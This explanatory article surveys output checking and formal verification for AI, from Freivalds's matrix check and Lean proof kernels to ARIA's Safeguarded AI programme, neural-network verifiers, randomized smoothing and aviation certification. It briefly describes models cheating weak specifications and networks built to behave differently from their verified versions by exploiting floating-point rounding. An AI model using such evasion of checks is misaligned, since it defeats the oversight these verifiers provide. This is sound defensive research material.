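### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

Many engineering calculations multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a black box gives C as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this answer without computing the product. The checker tosses a coin to set each entry of a vector *r* to 0 or 1. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final vector with C times *r*. If AB = C, the two vectors always match.

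Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the black box returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

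The checker misses this error half the time, and it never misses a wrong product more often than that, whatever the size of the matrices or the number of errors. To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry *d* in row *i* and column *j* of D is not zero. Entry *i* of D*r* is then *d* × *rⱼ* plus terms that don't involve *rⱼ*. For any fixed results of the other coin flips, this sum has one value if *rⱼ* is 0 and a different value if *rⱼ* is 1. At most one of those values can be zero, so the checker catches the error with probability at least 1/2.

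With fresh coin tosses each time, the chance of missing an error in 30 trials is at most 2⁻³⁰, just under 10⁻⁹. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each of these products takes about *n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, thirty trials take about 9 billion multiplications, while computing the matrix product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion. Faster methods exist for large matrices, but they also need more than *n*² operations. For matrices smaller than about 90 × 90, the schoolbook method takes fewer multiplications than the 30 trials.

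Showing by testing alone that a component fails less than once in 10⁹ hours would take three billion hours, because all the evidence has to come from the component's behaviour. The randomness in this check comes from the checker's coin tosses, so the bound holds for every A, B and C, even if an adversary chose C, as long as the adversary didn't know the tosses in advance. Anyone who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could change the second column of C without being detected. The check also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the two sides can differ slightly even when C is right, so the checker needs a tolerance, which can let small errors through.

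### Answers that come with a certificate

Freivalds's checker needs only the input and the answer, but some answers are hard to check without help. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of sorting a list of numbers. A checker can confirm in one pass that the result is in ascending order, but confirming that it contains the same numbers as the original list is essentially as hard as sorting. If the sorting program also records where each number came from, the checker can confirm that the numbers match in one more pass.

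Such a record is a certificate, and a program that supplies one with every answer is a certifying algorithm. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues report in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that more than 100 are known, including algorithms for most problems in an introductory algorithms course. Two of them adopted the approach after finding a bug in their software library. If a certificate fails the check, the user discards the answer, even though the error may be only in the certificate. The user has to understand why a valid certificate proves the answer, but not how the program found either of them.

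Some answers have no known short certificate. Suppose an AI looks for an inspection route that visits each of 50 substations exactly once. If it finds one, the route itself is the certificate. If it reports that no such route exists, it could in principle supply a proof, but nobody knows a form of proof that is always short enough to check quickly. Safety claims are often of this second kind. Certifying that no sequence of events leads to a blackout is usually much harder than certifying that a particular sequence does.

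### Proofs and programs written by AI

Mathematics suits this approach because a proof is already a certificate. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, a proof spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs in Lean. Researchers have since applied AI systems to open research problems.

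The kernel will reject a faulty argument, however persuasive, unless the kernel has a bug. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check proofs, so people can trust a proof that none of them could follow. They still have to read the statement of the theorem. If someone translating a conjecture into Lean accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the kernel will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the conjecture.

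A kernel can also check a proof that a program meets its specification for every input. This check happens once, before the program runs. Until recently, writing such proofs took too much work for most software. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a 1,000-line component of a compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Its proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's time. Another team instead made the same kind of component certify each translation, which took 200 extra lines of code and three weeks of one person's time. Certifying each translation can detect a bad one only after the compiler has produced it.

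AI widens the gap between writing code and proving it correct. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The work would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the compiler proof's rate, proving that much code correct would take 160,000 lines of proof and at least 16 years of expert work.

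AI could write the proofs too, and nobody would have to trust it, because the kernel checks the result. David Dalrymple, who designed the British programme, also sees this as a way to train better models. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, which funds the programme, Dalrymple argues that a kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the model has to prove its code correct in all cases. That is true, but a model can still cheat if the specification is weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

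There is evidence that proofs help in practice. Ammann reports that in HACMS, a US military research programme, software that included the formally verified seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same rows of memory repeatedly until bits flip in a neighbouring row. The proof remains valid, but the attack violates its assumption that memory keeps what the software stored there.

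### Checking a power schedule

The hospital grid's scheduler can propose a plan for the next 24 hours, which leaves time to check it. The checker takes the plan, a range of possible demand for each hour and the equipment's limits. It checks that the available power covers the highest demand in each range, that every generator has time to warm up and that no cable exceeds its rating. If demand in one hour could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.6 megawatts, a plan that makes only 4.5 megawatts available fails, even if the forecast is 4 megawatts. For a handful of generators, the check takes a few hundred comparisons.

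National grids need more checking. Their operators generally require the grid to survive the loss of any single line or generator. Checking 1,000 components for each of 24 hours takes 24,000 simulations, or four minutes at a hundredth of a second each. Checking every pair of losses would take about 12 million simulations and 33 hours, which is too long to finish before the day is over. The operators would have to use more computers, check only the most likely pairs or accept a weaker guarantee.

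A certificate can also show that no other plan would cost less. Suppose demand in one hour is 10 megawatts. Generator A can supply up to 6 megawatts at $100 per megawatt-hour, and generator B up to 8 at $150. The AI proposes 6 from A and 4 from B, for $1,200, and gives a single price, $150 per megawatt-hour, as a certificate. At that price, customers would pay $1,500 for the hour, A could profit by at most 6 × $50 = $300, and B would make no profit. The cost of any plan is what customers pay minus the generators' profits, so every plan must cost at least $1,500 − $300 = $1,200, which is what the proposed plan costs.

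If the AI supplies a poor price, such as $140, the same calculation gives a minimum of $1,160. A bad certificate makes the guarantee weaker but never false, so the operators would still know that the plan costs at most 3.5 percent more than necessary. Unlike a competitive ratio, this guarantee compares the plan with the best one for the forecast demand, not with the best one in hindsight.

Real schedules also involve decisions to start or stop generators, and a price alone is often not enough to prove that such a plan is optimal, so the certificate has to include a longer proof. In a thesis at Lund University, Oertel develops certificates for optimisation software that handles such yes-or-no decisions. The software's reasoning methods don't have to change, and a single formally verified checker works for several types of solver.

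However, the checker can accept unsafe plans if its list of limits doesn't match the actual grid. For example, if a contractor fits a smaller cable and nobody updates the records, the checker accepts plans that overload the cable. Retraining the network can't cause this kind of failure, and neither can unusual weather within the stated demand range.

### After a rejection

A mathematician whose AI produces a faulty proof can ask for another. If each attempt independently has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is about 1 percent. A grid scheduler can also try again, but it has a deadline, and its attempts aren't independent. In an unfamiliar storm, all 20 plans may have the same flaw. The operators therefore need a fallback plan that has already passed the check, such as running every generator, and the guarantee against blackouts depends on that plan. Runtime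 assurance relies on a fallback in the same way, but it checks single actions of a moving system rather than whole answers.

Other tasks have no precise specification to check an answer against. No short calculation confirms that a patient has sepsis or that a camera image contains no pedestrian. Namjoshi and Zuck describe certifying a machine-learning model with an imprecise or incomplete specification as an open problem in their field.

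### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend checking from answers to consequences. A checker that compares a plan with a list of limits deals only with inputs and outputs, but a hospital cares about what happens to its patients. To prove anything about outcomes, engineers need a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects the world. The paper calls its approach guaranteed safe AI, and builds it from three components:

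| Component | What it does | A weak version | A strong version | On the hospital grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings | A trained black-box simulator | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics | Equations for generators, battery, cables, weather and demand |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A rule in plain English that another AI interprets | A comprehensive set of rules in formal logic | "The chance of losing power to an operating theatre is below one in a million per year" |
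| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof that the chance of failure is below a stated limit | A proof covering every plan, or a check of each plan before use |

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where its predictions are uncertain, it should if possible err towards including too many outcomes. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can examine its outputs instead of its internal workings.

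Specifications are hard to write for AI systems with broad tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. A simpler rule, such as a ban on certain words, may track harm well until a capable AI searches for outputs that satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety has this problem, since developers always have to define what a system should do.

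They also list narrower uses that need less modelling, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A ban on listed sequences is easy to check, but a ban on every dangerous sequence, including ones nobody has studied, requires a model of how molecules affect the human body.

### Whether anyone can model the world closely enough

A common objection is that the physical world is too complex to model accurately enough for such proofs. Chaotic systems such as weather amplify small errors. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws. On the hospital grid, the model might include a rule that the reserve generator always starts within an hour. If the model omits the fact that diesel thickens in severe cold, the hospital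 could lose power even though the proof is valid.

The first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in 10,000, a proof covering a year gives only 42 percent confidence. Reaching 99 percent requires an ε of about one in 870,000. To establish that from records, operators would need about 300 years without a discrepancy between the model and reality. The formula is correct, but relying on it means testing the world model instead of the AI.

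Engineers can avoid some of this by modelling less precisely. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things people might do and proving safety for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. This is sound if the set is large enough, but like a very cautious monitor, it can rule out almost everything the AI could do.

They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if someone or something can predict the world accurately. So, they conclude, if AI can be that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks. An AI can correct its plan as events unfold, and it needs only one route to succeed, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in a neural network, in a form nobody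 can audit. The argument also doesn't apply to harm caused by incompetence, such as a blackout caused by an ordinary scheduler.

The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an inspector who reads "the generator always starts within an hour" can ask about cold weather, while a million successful test runs give the inspector no stated assumption to question. But the fact that other methods have the same weakness doesn't show that a world model can reach the accuracy a hospital needs.

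AI may help build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model as they act and build a simpler, logical version of it for a verifier to analyse. The paper cites research in which engineers could measure the error this simplification introduces. But a learned world model can also fail under distribution shift, as the original network could.

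How accurate a model of the world must be depends on the specification. Engineers already model generators and cables well enough to run power grids, and those models would support useful proofs about overloads. Nobody has the model of people and society needed to prove that an AI adviser will never harm anyone.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. Ammann writes that its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded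 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. Dalrymple told ARIA that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

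In a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann concedes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the near term. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can raise their targets as AI improves.

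ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure to model the physical world. But the change also moves the programme to an area where the modelling objection is weakest, because programming languages, unlike weather, can have exact mathematical definitions. Balancing supply and demand on an energy grid remains a possible demonstration. As of early December 2026, the programme's page describes aims and funded projects for grids and other physical systems, but doesn't describe any such system running under one of the programme's guarantees.

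The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit carefully. A proof-checking kernel can catch a false proof from an unreliable model, but it can't detect that a world model omits a factor such as cold. Part of the funding therefore goes to tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions and present them to human reviewers. Ammann also lists as an open question how much of this work people can safely delegate to AI.

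## Proving properties of the network itself

Checking each schedule catches a bad one only after the network has produced it. Operators who have the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can search for bad schedules before deployment. The weights make the network a known function, so a program called a verifier can try to prove that every input in a stated region leads to an acceptable output. A single proof could cover all 10³⁰ states of the hospital grid. It would also rule out the function *g*, which passes every test but shuts down the generators on one untested input, because the verifier analyses the weights that cause the shutdown.

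Engineers give the verifier two formulas, one for the region of inputs and one for the property the outputs must have. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample (an input in the region whose output violates the property), or it reaches the time limit without an answer.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

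*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Suppose *y* is the power a generator should supply, so it must never be negative. Bound propagation calculates a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 0 and 2, and so is its ReLU. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, so its ReLU is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1.

That bound is true but too weak to prove the property. It combines the lowest value of one ReLU, which requires both inputs to be 0, with the highest value of the other, which requires *x*₁ to be 1, and no input meets both conditions.

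Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Substituting this line for the second ReLU gives *y* ≥ *x*₁/2 + 3*x*₂/2 − 1/2, which is at least −1/2. This bound is closer to the one needed, but it still doesn't prove the property.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂. If *x*₁ is smaller, the second ReLU outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Neither expression can be negative, and the two cases cover every input, so *y* ≥ 0.

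The choice of split matters. If the verifier instead cut the square of possible inputs into 10,000 small squares and used simple ranges in each, it would prove only that *y* ≥ −0.01. Finer squares would bring the bound closer to 0 without reaching it.

Verifiers for larger networks repeat these steps many times. They calculate bounds, pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem into one case for each sign, and recalculate the bounds. When the bounds prove the property for a case, the verifier discards that case.

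### Why no verifier is fast on every network

With 300 uncertain ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a large family of search problems that no known method always solves quickly.

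Their proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)),

which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over *n* clauses reaches *n* only if all of them hold. A verifier that can tell whether the network's output ever reaches *n* can therefore solve any 3-SAT problem. (Extra ReLUs force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1.)

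### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The existing design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced it with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and it outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

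The researchers wrote ten properties. For two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead, Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict". Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

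It also found a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network could give an advisory that violated its specification and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

For another property, Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the property had not allowed for. A verifier can show that a network violates a specification, but people have to decide whether the network or the specification is wrong.

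None of these proofs shows that two aircraft won't collide. That also depends on how the aircraft move after each advisory, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

### What current verifiers can prove

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It combines bounds like the straight line above with branch and bound, and runs both on graphics processors. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds.

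| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 36 of 45 |
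| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet the winner solved every case for it. In some of those cases only one pixel can change, which leaves few ReLUs uncertain. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had also removed cases that a simple method could prove. The solved fractions are therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for estimating how often a verifier will succeed on a new network.

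Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This result warrants some caution because the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

The power-grid benchmark is closest to the hospital's problem. Its networks predict how to run a grid for a given demand. The designers attached the grid's physical equations to each network, so a verifier can check that supply balances demand and that lines, generators and voltages stay within their limits. But each case covers only demand close to one known profile, and allows small violations. The hospital would need a proof that covers its whole range of demand and also accounts for generator warm-up times.

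Verifiers can also check a learned recoverable set before a monitor relies on it. In one benchmark, verifiers must determine whether such a set excludes every forbidden state and whether a system that enters the set stays there. Unlike most of the image benchmarks, it covers the entire range of states. The winning verifier proved six of the twelve cases and found counterexamples in the other six. But these systems have only two to six state variables, and the proofs depend on the equations of motion built into the benchmark.

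Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty in the main track. The winner received one, and the fourth-place tool received 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none and solved 3,108 cases. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

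### Local robustness

Engineers can define when a schedule meets demand, but nobody has a formula for which pixel patterns show a stop sign. For image classifiers, verifiers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image *x* with radius δ if it gives the same label to every image in which each pixel value is within δ of its value in *x*.

A locally robust network gives stable answers, but they can still be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "speed limit" is locally robust everywhere. Researchers can partly address this by measuring certified accuracy, the share of images with known labels that the network classifies both correctly and robustly.

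Networks trained for guarantees over larger regions lose more accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, one network classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2 percent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent.

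Larger regions also take longer to verify. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

The stickers that turned a stop sign into a speed-limit sign changed a few pixels a lot, so a proof for changes of 8 levels would not have covered them. Moving the camera can change many pixels at once. One competition benchmark covers camera movements, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, which allows more realistic changes, but only those the second network can generate.

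A proof for one photograph also doesn't apply to the next. A car could in principle run a verifier on every new camera image, but the image benchmarks typically allow a minute or more per case. Even an instant proof would show only that small changes to the image don't affect the label.

Networks with few inputs and a written specification are much better suited to verification. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so the proofs about them cover whole classes of encounters instead of small neighbourhoods around recorded ones.

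### When the running program differs from the proved one

Most verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. But computers round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of the steps. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format gets 0, because that format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Graphics processors also add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

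According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented inputs that exposed false results from two verifiers.

An attacker can exploit the gap. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect how the computer they run on does arithmetic. In a simplified version, a few neurons calculate the sum above, and later layers reverse the network's answer if the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the exact network is safe while the deployed one gives wrong answers. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of such networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic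 doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

For a network that nobody has tampered with, a safety margin may be enough. If engineers can show that rounding changes an output by at most 0.001, they can prove that the exact output is at least 0.001 and conclude that the computed output is never negative. This is easier for networks that use fixed-point numbers, because their rounding errors have a known limit. Engineers can also verify the program code that implements the network, including its rounding, but operators then have to run exactly that code with the same arithmetic.

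Rounding also complicates scoring in the competition, because an input can violate a property when the verifier runs the network but narrowly satisfy it when the organisers do. In 2026 the organisers gave full points for counterexamples that missed violating the property by no more than 0.0001, but didn't treat them as evidence against a tool that had proved the property. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same case and both receive full points.

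### Randomized smoothing

Operators without access to the weights can still get a guarantee of local robustness, but for a modified classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a wrapper that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. By definition, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network is most likely to give under this noise.

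If that label has probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.99 this number is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attacker could therefore change 100 values by about 30 levels out of 255 each, but could not change all 150,528 values of a standard-sized image by even one level each.

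The theorem makes no assumptions about the original network. As the centre of the noise moves away from the image, the label loses probability fastest if the decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the direction of movement. If 99 percent of the noise around the image falls on the near side, this surface must be 2.33 standard deviations away. The label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the surface, at a distance of 1.16. A network with this boundary would give the same probabilities, so no method that uses only those probabilities can prove a larger radius.

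In practice the operators have to estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a confidence of 99.9 percent. If 99,100 copies get the same label, the operators can be 99.9 percent confident that *p* is at least 0.99 and report a radius of 1.16. The remaining 0.1 percent is the chance that unlucky noise makes the reported radius too large. This chance applies to each image separately, so about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong.

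As in Freivalds's check of a matrix product, the randomness comes from the checker's own draws, so high confidence is easy to get. If all 100,000 copies agree, tightening the error chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the certified radius only from about 1.91 to 1.77. The chance of an accident could still be higher than one in a billion, because the confidence doesn't cover whether the label is correct, whether future images will resemble the training data or whether changes will stay within the radius. It also doesn't apply to the original network, which may still change its label after a tiny change to the image.

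Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the network has to recognise images through heavy noise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier labelled 57 percent of images correctly, but only 37 percent of all images were labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least 1. Each certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Getting only a label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but that label has its own small chance of differing from the certified one.

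If no label is clearly ahead among the noisy copies, the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force this by altering an image by slightly less than the smoothed classifier's true radius, which makes two labels almost equally likely. The certificate remains valid, but the system gets no answer and must use its fallback.

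## What regulators accept today

An aircraft maker can use a wrapper or a proof only if an aviation authority accepts it. For conventional software, authorities require rigorous development but don't normally require a measured failure rate. The degree of rigour depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A (the strictest) to E. Developers demonstrate much of that rigour with two kinds of evidence, neither of which works for a neural network.

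### Why tracing and test coverage fail

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code their tests run.

Suppose a warning system sounds an alarm if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. If no test goes below 500 feet, the line that sounds the alarm never runs, and coverage stays under 100 percent. Engineers then know that a test is missing or that the code does something nobody asked for. At level A, they must also show that altitude and gear position can each change the result independently.

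A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and runs the same operations for every input. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore reach 100 percent code coverage. Testing one encounter between two aircraft runs all 300 ReLUs of an early ACAS Xu network, but tries only one of up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. So full coverage no longer suggests that the network's range of behavior has been tested.

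Tracing fails because training sets the network's weights, and nobody can name the requirement that an individual weight implements. In slides from the committee writing a new standard for learned components, SAE International (2025) likewise explains that the machine develops the low-level design and that engineers can't trace it directly to what the aircraft needs.

Apart from small rounding differences, a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, as Bezzecchi and colleagues say. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore mostly wrong about the networks in question when it adds that repeating a test can't verify a network because its output is non-deterministic. Verifying these networks by testing is difficult because a correct answer for one input is weak evidence about the next.

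### What Europe asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), is to connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

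EASA also publishes a non-binding Concept Paper that shows applicants what evidence they can expect to provide. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI, and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent.

The central idea is learning assurance. Since engineers can't trace a model's weights to requirements, they have to show that they found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on. They start by defining an operational design domain, the range of conditions the model is meant to handle, and then have to show that their data cover it.

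*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps within the operational design domain (ODD), and suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking each one for enough data and stable behaviour. Five conditions, such as cloud cover, sun angle, slope, distance and sideways offset, with ten intervals each, give 100,000 boxes, and twelve conditions give a trillion. Even when every box has data, the points between the samples remain untested.

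Another objective is to provide quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to assess it. Suppose a network gets 1 percent of 10,000 independent test images wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate on new images is at most 2.2 percent, a margin of 1.2 percentage points. With a million test images, the margin would shrink to 0.12 points.

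A generalisation bound permits failures up to the stated rate, and it applies only while new images come from the same distribution as the test images. It therefore can't show that the model "will not fail under new inputs", which is how Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the purpose of this evidence. EASA also treats local robustness proofs as possible evidence. These hold for every input in a region, but the regions are usually small. So most of what EASA asks for is statistical, and the worst-case proofs cover little of the operational domain.

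### The exclusion of levels A and B

EASA limited the use of this evidence in Issue 02. At first it will accept only applications in which the learned part contains no items at level A or B. For air traffic control software, the exclusion also covers a level that EASA's table aligns with C. EASA's reasons were that experience with the guidance was limited and that nobody yet had an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives.

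The arithmetic of testing gives another reason. For large aeroplanes, authorities attach a maximum probability to each severity of failure, and the number of failure-free hours needed to demonstrate it with 95 percent confidence is about three divided by that probability:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Learned items under Issue 02 |
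|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | Excluded |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | Excluded |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Considered |
| D | Minor | No comparable limit | – | Considered |

A hundred aircraft flying day and night would log 300,000 hours in about four months, but 30 million hours would take them 34 years. These probabilities apply to failures of whole systems, and certification doesn't normally assign a failure rate to software. Still, EASA's cutoff is close to the point where testing alone becomes impractical.

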